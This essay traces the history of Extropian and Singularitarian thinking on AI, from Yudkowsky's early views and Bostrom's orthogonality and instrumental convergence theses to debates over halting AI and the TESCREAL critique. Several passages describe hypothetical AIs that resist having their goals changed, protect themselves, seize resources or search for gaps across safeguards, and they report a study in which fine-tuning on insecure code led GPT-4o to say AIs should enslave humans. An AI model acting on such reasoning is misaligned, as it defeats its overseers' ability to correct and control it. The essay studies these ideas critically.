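*That Tiny Note of Discord*, another essay in the series, describes how he began to change his mind in 2000. He realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His first answer was that respecting their wishes wouldn't be especially right in a meaningless universe. But these people would then have a good reason to oppose his project, and he hated the thought of anyone fighting over the Singularity. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, probably shared their preference.

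Yudkowsky therefore started to design a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. He thought of this as a small repair, but it required him to work out how to write a morality into a program, which he had not needed to do while he expected the AI to discover morality for itself. Looking back, he thought his reasons for starting had hardly mattered, and that he changed his mind because he had finally begun to work on the details.

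Yudkowsky was partway through this change when Eugen Leitl asked him on the Extropians list how he could predict what a self-improving AI would do. On 18 September 2000 he answered that either it would be friendly, or it would not, or he had failed to understand what was going on. He added that "all else being equal, it should be friendly." He proposed to build the AI well inside "friendly space", the range of possible minds that people would call friendly. He said the edges might be vague, but he could tell a skyscraper from a hut without an exact definition of either.

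The next day another member, Samantha Atkins, objected that Yudkowsky's three possibilities were equally likely, all else being equal. She wrote that he had not defined friendly space well enough or shown that he could keep an AI inside it. She also asked whether he was relying on an objective morality that any two sufficiently intelligent beings would have to accept. Her suspicion was reasonable, because he had written that the separate parts of a very large AI would no more disagree about motives than about arithmetic. But those parts might agree only because they started with the same goals, so the remark doesn't settle what he believed. His advice to aim for friendly space is better evidence that his views had changed, because it assumes that a very intelligent mind could be outside that space. In 1996 he had expected intelligence to bring every Power into it.

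### Friendliness as something to build

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated benevolence as a design problem. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to share the vices that evolution gave people, as he had earlier told den Otter. He thought such traits were no more likely to appear in source code by accident than pizza was to grow on palm trees. He used this argument mainly to reassure people who feared that AIs would rebel. But evolution produced human kindness too, so the argument also implies that an AI will not be kind unless somebody makes it so.

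He was sure that programmers would make mistakes, including mistakes about what is good, so he did not want them to give the AI a final definition. He compared three ways in which an AI might represent its goal:

- **Whatever is stored under the name "Friendliness".** The AI could then succeed by replacing the stored content with something easier to achieve.
- **A fixed description**, such as fulfilling requests without violating anyone's wishes. The AI could no longer cheat, but it would resist if the programmers tried to correct the description, because a corrected AI would do less of what the old description required.
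- **Something outside the AI that the description only approximates.** What the programmers say about Friendliness is then evidence about it, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the weather.

Yudkowsky chose the last of these and worked through an example. An AI is 90 percent sure that some action is Friendly. It knows that programmers object to about nine in ten unFriendly actions and almost never object to Friendly ones. If they object to this one, the AI becomes 99.9 percent sure that it is unFriendly. If they say nothing, its confidence that the action is Friendly rises to about 95 percent, because they would probably have objected to an unFriendly one. An AI like this would want its programmers to keep correcting it, since it cannot act in a Friendly way without knowing what Friendliness is.

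Yudkowsky acknowledged that the design is awkwardly circular. The AI has to believe that its programmers know what Friendliness is, and it gets that belief from the programmers. If it caught them lying about something basic, it might have to throw out nearly everything they had taught it. He hoped to reduce this danger by also teaching the AI how people arrive at their moral views, so that it could correct its teachers' mistakes.

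In the same book, he returned to his old search for justification, now in the form of a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. This rule leaves nothing valid when applied to the whole history of the universe, because nothing was valid before life began. In 2001 he answered that a rule which abolishes every reason also abolishes the reason for following it. He still considered an objective morality possible, and wrote "I'll take that if I can get it", but he wanted an AI that would behave well without one. It would judge each part of its morality by the rest, as someone who believes in fairness may notice that another of their beliefs is unfair. The AI could improve its morality this way only if it started with a good deal of human morality. In 1996, by contrast, he had expected a Power to see through the values that people gave it.

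### Any goal, any intelligence

*Creating Friendly AI* also discusses how a harmless request could end in disaster. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and the AI converts the whole Solar System into computers to work on it, killing everyone without any hostility toward them. Yudkowsky called the conversion a "convergent" subgoal because more computing power helps with many goals. He did not think the scenario was a very serious problem. He thought an AI that solved mathematical problems for people's benefit would see that killing them defeated the purpose, and that it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" to make the proof an AI's only ultimate goal.

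*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) took the danger more seriously and based its argument on two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

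Bostrom drew some support from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact and still not care about any of them. He also quoted Yudkowsky's description of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently thought attractiveness was a property of the woman that any creature would respond to. Yudkowsky had thought of rightness in much the same way in 1996.

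Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals. He developed it from earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has a reason to protect itself, as den Otter had said of any mind with goals. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then calculate fewer digits. More intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy would help too. People might get in its way, and their bodies and cities are made of material it could use.

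A modest goal is not necessarily safer. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep building better equipment to check its count, because it can never be completely certain that the count is right. If the first check leaves a 1 percent chance of error and each further check removes nine tenths of what is left, the tenth check reduces the chance of error only very slightly. But that is still an improvement, so the machine has no reason to stop unless checking sacrifices something else it values.

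Bostrom said that these pressures have exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win other agents' trust, for instance by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting them verify it. It might even prefer to be less intelligent if thinking takes a lot of resources. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

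The pressure to keep one's goals conflicts most directly with Yudkowsky's early argument, in which a Power examines its built-in goals, finds them arbitrary and looks for a better one. The pi machine could examine its goal and agree that it was arbitrary. But if it then considered becoming ethical, it would keep its goal, because that future would contain more digits of pi.

### What a moral realist can say

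Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. Their best reply starts with pain. Someone in agony doesn't need a further goal to explain why it should stop, because knowing what agony is like seems to be enough. If so, there is at least one self-justifying goal, much as Yudkowsky hoped. An intelligent mind can see that its own position is not special, so it should conclude that other people's agony is bad for the same reason. On this view, a machine that predicted human behaviour perfectly but missed this point would lack important knowledge, and so be less intelligent than it seemed.

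Bostrom argues that a machine unmoved by the badness of pain could still be very good at getting what it wants. Even if nobody can fully understand that pain is bad without being moved by it, a machine might lack the ability to understand this fully, or have another desire that outweighs it. To explain the difference between being clever and being fully rational, he borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. His preference may well be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

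This defeats the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but a realist can still make a weaker claim that is harder to refute. The orthogonality thesis is only that intelligent minds with terrible goals are possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. If the abilities that let a mind correct a mistaken theory in physics also help it correct bad values, most minds that people actually build might improve morally as they become more intelligent. The evidence from human history is mixed. Moral arguments helped to end slavery, but highly intelligent people had also defended it.

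Even if the realist is right, people might not be safe. Tsiolkovsky thought it was kind to replace suffering creatures with happier ones. If that were a moral truth, a machine that understood and cared about it might replace humanity.

### Do more capable models have better values?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. They learn from human writing, which contains human values as well as knowledge, so a sensible answer from a model will normally be both correct and decent. The paper puts the probability that a model would propose a plan as alien to common sense as those in the standard disaster scenarios at zero. Zero is too low, because models can easily write such plans for a villain in a story. Developers also reward models for results in later training, which may teach them things that human writing did not.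 But the paper identifies a real difference between language models and the machines that Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagined, which started with nothing except what their programmers wrote.

If models absorb values along with knowledge, larger models might have values closer to those of people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested this on 75 model versions with 270 million to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He used the Moral Machine, an experiment that had collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. He gave most of the models 10,000 such dilemmas and measured how much each of nine factors, including age, species and the number of lives at stake, affected their choices. He then measured how far each model's pattern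 was from the human average.

The distance was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 percent closer to people (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance required a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for roughly half of the variation between models.

A model can become more like the average person without becoming better. Social status was one of the nine factors, and people in the original experiment tended to spare those with more of it, so a model could improve its score by favoring people of higher status. Takemoto also tested mostly models that developers had trained to follow instructions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of that training. By contrast, Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a psychological questionnaire about moral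 values and found that more capable models differed more from a representative sample of people.

A model can also identify what people approve of without acting on it. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports that all 24 models it tested associated altruism with good things, and that they rated their own altruism at about 78 percent of the maximum on average. When they had to choose between two actions, they took the altruistic one only 65.6 percent of the time, where random choice would give 50 percent. Individual models ranged from 47.9 to 85.4 percent.

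None of these results directly tests the 1996 argument, because all of these models were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky had claimed that a mind would become ethical whatever goals it started with. To test that, someone would have to give a capable model bad values and see whether it reasoned its way out of them.

Jan Betley and colleagues came close to doing this by accident in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The training had changed its values much more than its knowledge, as the orthogonality thesis would allow, and its knowledge of ethics did not prevent the change. But the change also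 spread from code to unrelated subjects, which suggests that a model's values are not completely independent of what it has learned. The model had learned from a great deal of text about both villains and good people, and could imitate either.

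## Build it first or stop it?

By 2001 Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would be friendly only if people designed it very carefully. He was still in a hurry to build one, because he expected some other technology to kill everyone first. He now wants governments to stop anyone from building one, so he has to answer several objections he once made himself.

### The race against nanotechnology

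In January 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". He expected well-meaning researchers to publish what they knew, after which somebody would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of tiny machines that turn everything around them into copies of themselves. By March he thought a nanotechnology war could come as early as 2003. He wrote that he would not have minded waiting ten thousand years for the Singularity if every year of delay had not given humanity another chance to wipe itself out.

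How much hurry is justified depends on the yearly risk of extinction from other technologies. Suppose a project has a 30 percent chance of producing a friendly AI if it finishes now, and other technologies have a 5 percent chance of killing everyone in any given year. Humanity then has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years (0.95¹⁰), so waiting that long makes sense only if it raises the project's chance of success above 50 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.6). If the yearly risk is only 0.1 percent, a rise to just over 30.3 percent is enough. Yudkowsky's forecasts implied a yearly risk of at least 5 percent.

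On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a strategy for reaching the Singularity by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose these dates as deadlines for getting there before nanotechnology arrived, and did not think they were the most likely dates. Volunteers would develop a basic AI in the open, and companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write. The resulting industry would improve it until a nonprofit institute could pay for the final, self-improving version. He estimated the work could start with about $100,000.

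The plan also covered several disasters. If nanotechnology came first, survivors might live in space stations, or someone might run a crude AI, designed in advance, on the much faster computers nanotechnology would allow. An "Australian Backup Initiative" would preserve AI research through a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky treated regulation as another obstacle. He wanted supporters to oppose laws against AI research and evade any that passed. He said they should keep copies of their work in several countries and be prepared to move to Australia or even China. If necessary, programmers could contribute anonymously. He thought there was a slight chance that legislators would drop a ban if they saw that the project would go abroad.

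### An institute for building it

The Singularity Institute, founded that July, therefore began as an organisation for building a superintelligence. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the Institute's website from October 2000. The Institute's staff wrote there that they believed their design would be friendly to humanity, and that the Institute would not exist if they didn't believe this. They expected to have an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

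By then they had dropped the plan for an open industry, because Yudkowsky now thought a small private team might be enough. The Institute's first purpose, to create a Friendly AI, stayed on its tax forms until 2006. Timelines shows how that purpose then changed. In 2007 the Institute added support for other people's research, and in 2010 it put the theory of safe AI first. Since 2013 its stated purpose has been to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary".

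Nick Bostrom also thought superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. He argued in 2002 that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. He added that a superintelligence could help them defend against dangerous nanomachines, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

### Bill Joy's alternative

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had similar fears but drew the opposite conclusion. In an essay for Wired in April 2000, he argued that people should relinquish the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. These technologies worried him more than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, and because a small group might not need rare materials or large factories to use them. But a ban is hard to enforce when the work doesn't require such materials or factories, since inspectors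 have less to look for.

In April 2001 Eugen Leitl told the Extropians that Joy was "right on the money", though Leitl only wanted people to wait until they were ready. Yudkowsky replied that Joy was so unwilling to accept any risk of extinction that he would choose a much larger one for a slight chance of avoiding it. As an example, he compared accepting a 20 percent risk with a plan that had a 1 percent chance of removing the risk and a 99 percent chance of raising it to 60 percent. The risk would rise because rogue groups would develop the technology in secret. The plan's total risk is 59.4 percent.

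The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky chose the numbers to suit his argument. If a failed ban means a 60 percent risk and no ban means a 20 percent risk, the ban is still better as long as it has more than a two-thirds chance of working. If a failed ban is no more dangerous than no ban, even a small chance of success makes it worth trying.

### The exchange of June 2002

Leitl and Yudkowsky debated this question in June 2002. Another member, Lee Corbin, had said that somebody would build a powerful AI, so it was best to encourage builders who wanted theirs to be nice. Leitl replied on 8 June that this assumed nobody could intervene. He thought humans would be in danger as long as they had slow biological brains and depended on a fragile natural environment. He said people should hold back the most dangerous experiments during this "window" of vulnerability and work on making themselves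 less vulnerable. He did not object to AIs as clever as insects or small mammals.

The next day Leitl wrote that any self-improving AI that took off would by default be a "Blight", like the destructive Power in Vinge's novel. It would kill everything on Earth as a side effect of its growth and then spread into space. He argued that its builders could not prevent this, because they were not Powers themselves and could not foresee how it would develop.

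Yudkowsky denied that he was trying to control the AI's development in advance. As in *Creating Friendly AI*, he wanted the AI to learn to correct its programmers' moral mistakes. He also thought that anyone clever enough to build such an AI with the computers of 2002 probably wouldn't make it badly. This was much too optimistic, because someone may know how to make a program improve itself without knowing how to give it good goals.

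Leitl said he didn't trust Yudkowsky, or anyone else "who goes on two legs", to build such an AI. Yudkowsky replied, "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI." He agreed that no individual should shape humanity's whole future. He said a Friendly AI would give its programmers no special status, and would listen to Leitl if Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky. But Leitl had pointed out that creating something to make a decision is itself a decision, and somebody still had to decide to build the AI and judge when it was ready.

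They also disagreed about enforcement. Leitl assumed the AI would act as a Sysop and physically prevent people from breaking its rules. He called absolute enforcement by a "local deity" intrinsically evil, however good the deity was. He preferred rules people agree on among themselves, because people can change those rules and no person is omnipotent.

Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between stopping a gun from firing at someone and threatening the gunman with prison, except that the first works better and causes less fear. He used the abolition of slavery as an example, but slavery also supports Leitl's point, because the people who hid runaway slaves were breaking the law and perfect enforcement would have stopped them. By this time Yudkowsky regretted raising the Sysop at all, because it kept distracting people from his ideas about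 Friendly AI.

### "WHAT IS YOUR SCENARIO?"

Leitl wanted a ban on research that might lead to a runaway AI, but said that enforcement was a separate issue. Yudkowsky called enforcement "the crux of the entire issue". He predicted that attempts to slow AI down would affect nonprofit and university research first, then companies, and only then the military. They would also slow liberal democracies before rogue states, so the least careful builders would gain the lead.

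On 8 June Yudkowsky had demanded an alternative in capital letters: "WHAT IS YOUR SCENARIO?" Leitl answered that he had no specific scenario because he was "just a monkey". He hoped that people would eventually upload themselves, so that they could think as fast as an AI and live without the Earth's biosphere. He had once suggested that five uploads might put off enhancing themselves while they uploaded millions of other people and scattered them across the Solar System, but he now called this idiotic. Yudkowsky objected that if there were enough computing power to run millions of uploads, somebody would already have used some of it to build an AI in a basement.

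Michael Roy Ames (2002) thought it was impossible to restrict experiments that could run on millions of ordinary computers, and he equated relinquishment with suicide. Finney thought both sides were assuming too much, because there was little evidence that anyone was close to human-level AI. Two years earlier, Finney had predicted that society would see superhuman AI coming and might restrict research by creating "Turing Police", a name from William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. He later said he was not recommending this.

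On 12 June Rafal Smigrodzki asked Leitl how many police and soldiers a ban would need. Leitl replied the next day that he had no time for a proper analysis, but he listed some measures:

- Make software companies liable for insecure products, so that a runaway AI would find fewer computers to take over.
- Monitor network traffic and build ways to cut off parts of the network.
- Track hardware purchases, published research and competent AI researchers.
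- Require strict containment for dangerous experiments.

Smigrodzki thought an effective ban would need a global government, surveillance of all advanced computers and a willingness to destroy countries that refused to take part. In his view, governments would not be frightened enough to agree until it was too late. He expected a desktop computer to match the brain's hardware by 2020, when even "garden-variety religious nuts" might build a god.

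Leitl expected human-level AI to take decades and need enormous amounts of hardware. He wrote that a facility housing that hardware would be harder to hide than a cannabis farm, and that governments could regulate it as they regulate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Smigrodzki then asked why Leitl was so angry at researchers he considered incompetent. Leitl admitted that no current project was a threat, but said that "the memes are dangerous" because they might inspire more capable people.

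In May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to name one enforceable regulation that would make a safe Singularity more likely, and said that nobody had yet managed it. Hibbard replied that AI would probably be unsafe without regulation, and that this was a reason to regulate it even though he didn't have all the answers. His argument supports working on regulation, but it doesn't show that any particular regulation would help.

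### More's proactionary principle

Max More was more worried about excessive caution. Many environmentalists supported a precautionary principle, whose strong form bars the use of a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2004) proposed an alternative that grew out of an Extropy Institute summit and started from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under his principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should judge its risks by the available science rather than by public opinion, and should count what people would lose without it. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) welcomed the idea as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies and longer lives.

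The principle works fairly well for a new medical treatment, because doctors can start with a few patients and stop if something goes wrong. It is harder to apply to superintelligence. In a later version of *The Proactionary Principle*, immediate and fairly certain threats take priority over distant and uncertain ones, but irreversible harms also take priority over temporary ones. In 2004 extinction by a superintelligence was a distant and uncertain threat, but also an irreversible one, so someone could use the principle to justify either ignoring it or giving it priority over everything else.

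### How Yudkowsky changed sides

Yudkowsky's main reasons for hurrying gradually disappeared. The nanotechnology war did not come, and he found that making an AI friendly was much harder than he had thought. Meanwhile, others made rapid progress with neural networks, which he regards as black boxes because nobody understands in detail how they reach their answers.

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track every advanced AI chip sold and limit the computing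 power anyone could use for training. He also said they should be willing to destroy illegal data centres by airstrike.

In 2002, Leitl proposed tracking hardware purchases, and Smigrodzki thought a ban would require military force. By 2025, Yudkowsky wanted both hardware tracking and a ban backed by military force. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient ways to build AI.

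### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky, More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More debated online without a moderator. The published accounts are not neutral. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project accuses Yudkowsky of treating speculation as prediction, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a supporter of rapid AI development. The fullest account, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), is unsigned, but its summary of the main arguments matches Mindplex's.

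Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built as a black box would kill everyone, whether or not it was a language model. More asked why many AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals is no safer than an AI with one if none of the goals is friendly to you, just as Bill Gates wants many things but isn't going to give you a billion dollars.

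More replied that everyone alive is already dying of ageing and that advanced AI might prevent it, so a halt would lead to deaths too. He also feared that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce one. He doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, partly because he thought they had not done anything truly novel. By August of the same year, however, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported original discoveries by AI, including an OpenAI model's solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

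Sandberg hoped that several imperfect safeguards would be enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If each of five safeguards stops nine in ten dangerous actions and they fail independently, one dangerous action in 100,000 gets past them all. But a superintelligence would look for actions that all five miss, so their failures would not be independent. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would fail eventually, and thought the practical question was whether people could add enough of them.

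Vita-More wanted people to merge with AI and to give some weight to its preferences, because a relationship in which one side takes everything doesn't last. This is good advice for dealing with a partner who needs our cooperation, but a superintelligence might not need it.

She also asked what Yudkowsky would do about a country that broke an agreement. He imagined that the United States and China had banned superintelligence, and that they would bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons if it tried to build one anyway. According to Mindplex, he would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

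### Have his old objections been answered?

Yudkowsky has answered, in theory, his own 2002 objection about who would slow down first. A treaty that also covered military projects, and that the two strongest powers enforced, would keep those projects from gaining the lead. In November 2025 researchers at his institute published a draft of such an agreement, but acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it. His objection would still apply to a law in a single country.

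The way the AI industry developed has done the most to answer Yudkowsky's demand for one enforceable regulation. In 1999 he thought that speeding up AI took little more equipment than a desktop computer and a compiler. The most capable models now need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Leitl wrongly expected researchers to breed AI by simulated evolution, but he was right that it would need facilities too large to hide.

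This advantage may not last. Sandberg pointed out in the debate that AI is becoming more efficient and therefore harder to monitor. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halves every year, a project that needs 100,000 today will need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to search ordinary offices as well as data centres, which would involve the kind of surveillance Smigrodzki described and could lead to the authoritarian regime More feared.

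Some people inside the industry now want governments to help slow or coordinate AI development. Zvi's *AI #156 Part 2* quotes Sam Altman saying the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Anthropic co-founder Clark has reported a statement in which about 1,337 employees ask the United States to help them pace AI progress. But inspectors can only report violations, and others have to act on them. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and nobody bombed its reactors. Yudkowsky's plan depends on governments fearing AI more than they feared North Korea's bomb.

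He also asked Leitl what would eventually make it safe to end a ban. His own answer in 2026 was very close to the one he had rejected. He said he had some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way. He imagined a hundred extremely cautious uploads who would modify one of themselves, watch what happened and proceed slowly. In 2002 he had thought uploading could not come before AI, because the computers it required would let somebody build an AI first. An enforced halt might now allow enough time for uploading, but it would have to last until people could copy a human brain, and nobody knows how long that will take.

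## How much of AI safety came from these groups?

Hardly anyone who works on AI safety today belonged to the Extropians list, and some were born after it started. But a few former members founded or joined the organisations that made the subject respectable. In one account, AI safety descends from the lists and inherited their beliefs and some of their donors. In another, its main ideas are much older, or came from machine-learning researchers with no connection to the Extropians. Both accounts can be partly right, because a group can spread an idea it didn't invent.

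### From the lists to Oxford and LessWrong

Nick Bostrom did the most to bring the lists' subjects into a university. In 1998 he and fellow philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to be more academic than the Extropians. In 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter about the institute, the money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million. Bostrom's share was enough to employ a few people for three years.

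One of his first hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Extropian, and Eric Drexler joined later. The institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years, then turned to AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning was improving quickly. Both subjects were favourites of the Extropians. The institute closed in April 2024 after years of quarrels with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

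Yudkowsky had no university post. In 2006 he began writing with Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Bostrom's institute sponsored, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist movement. Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, describes LessWrong's first audience as people Yudkowsky had gathered through the blog, the Singularity Institute and transhumanist mailing lists. Yudkowsky also wrote with Bostrom, and Ough sees this collaboration as the moment Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

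### Donors and founders

Brian Atkins paid for much of the Singularity Institute's early work. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, was later its largest donor for some years, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, also gave large sums. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg got an introduction to Thiel through the Institute's annual conference, and his investment firm became one of the first backers of their company, DeepMind. Legg had once worked for Ben Goertzel. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

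More money arrived after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Elon Musk praised the book, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million for research grants, which Ough calls the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the Oxford institute's biggest donor and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

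Sam Altman wrote that *Superintelligence* was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In February 2023 he posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a man who wanted to shut his company down, so he wasn't a neutral source, but the introduction to Thiel supports his claim about DeepMind. If he was right, the lists influenced the companies that build AI at least as much as the people who try to make it safe.

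The field has since grown far beyond these circles. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 percent (about 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4 percent (about 1,290) in 2025. Most of the new authors must have learned the subject from papers, courses and employers, so any influence the early mailing lists had on them was indirect.

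### The TESCREAL thesis

The most ambitious case that AI safety descends from these movements comes from Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies how AI harms marginalised groups. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Longtermists think our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

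The thesis makes a historical claim and a moral one. Torres sets out the history in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres treats the seven ideologies as a single entity that has existed since the late 1980s, because each grew out of earlier ones and the same people keep appearing in them. Torres considers this entity a central reason why companies are trying to build human-level AI, but accepts that Microsoft and Google also want to make money.

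There is good evidence that these groups shared members. Yudkowsky by himself connects the Extropians, the Singularitarians and the Rationalists. Effective altruism has a more separate origin. Ough traces it partly to Toby Ord, who read the philosopher Peter Singer on the duty to help distant strangers and pledged to give away much of his income. But Ord also worked at Bostrom's institute, and effective altruists later put a great deal of money into the subjects it studied. Cosmism fits this pattern least well, because only one of the three movements with that name, Goertzel's, came out of the mailing lists.

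The claim that this bundle caused the race to build AI is harder to support. Researchers have wanted machines with general human abilities since at least the 1950s, long before there were Extropians. The lists may explain why a few rich people would pay for such research in 2010, when most AI researchers avoided the subject, but they explain much less of the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have spent since chatbots became popular. Truthdig also calls the early investors longtermists, but the word "longtermism" dates from about 2017, and when Tallinn and Thiel invested, they were supporting an institute of Singularitarians.

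Gebru and Torres make the moral claim in an April 2024 paper, arguing that the values behind the pursuit of human-level AI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build such AI, and that talk of "safety" helps those people avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because researchers can develop safety procedures for those.

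As evidence, Torres points out that Julian Huxley, who coined "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also cites an early paper on threats to humanity's future, in which Bostrom included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humans became "less brainy but more fertile". But Bostrom said in the same paper that evolution was probably too slow for this to matter.

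The worst evidence is a 1996 message to the Extropian mailing list, in which Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the remark. He published the message himself in January 2023, after learning that Torres was likely to do so, and said he repudiated it completely. He blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for some differences in ability, but said that whether genes also contributed was outside his expertise. Torres did not think this statement withdrew the original claim.

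Huxley is weaker evidence of a link to eugenics than he first appears. He coined the word, but he did not control what later groups did with it, and the Extropians got the idea of becoming "transhuman" mainly through Robert Ettinger and FM-2030. Most transhumanists also want people to make their own choices about enhancement, which is very different from the compulsory sterilisation that many eugenicists supported. But the email shows that at least one important member held a belief central to the old eugenics, and a movement that prizes intelligence so highly has particular reason to worry about that.

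*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin. It argues that by the same reasoning, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be one too. This is a fair answer to the argument from Huxley, but Gebru and Torres also say that the old attitudes survive, and the origin of the ideas can't show whether that is true.

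Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's sample mentioned race, and none made it central. This is partly a result of the method. Each paper could belong to only one category, and the definition of "ethics" included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racist AI would usually have counted as ethics rather than safety. The figures are still good evidence that the two fields have divided the work and that safety researchers rarely consider race. They don't show that eugenics is the reason for this, especially since only 254 papers in the whole sample focused on race, and more than half of those came from three ethics conferences.

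Brennan grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym can help an outsider. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared premises as a single creed, and writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies accepts them all. For example, an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

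Brennan also argues that many of the disagreements are about facts. If you think AI may kill everyone within thirty years, you will worry about it more than about climate change even if you care only about people alive today. This is right, so somebody can reach the main conclusion of AI safety without any of the seven ideologies. But people's estimates of such dangers depend partly on whom they read and trust, so the movements could still influence their members' estimates.

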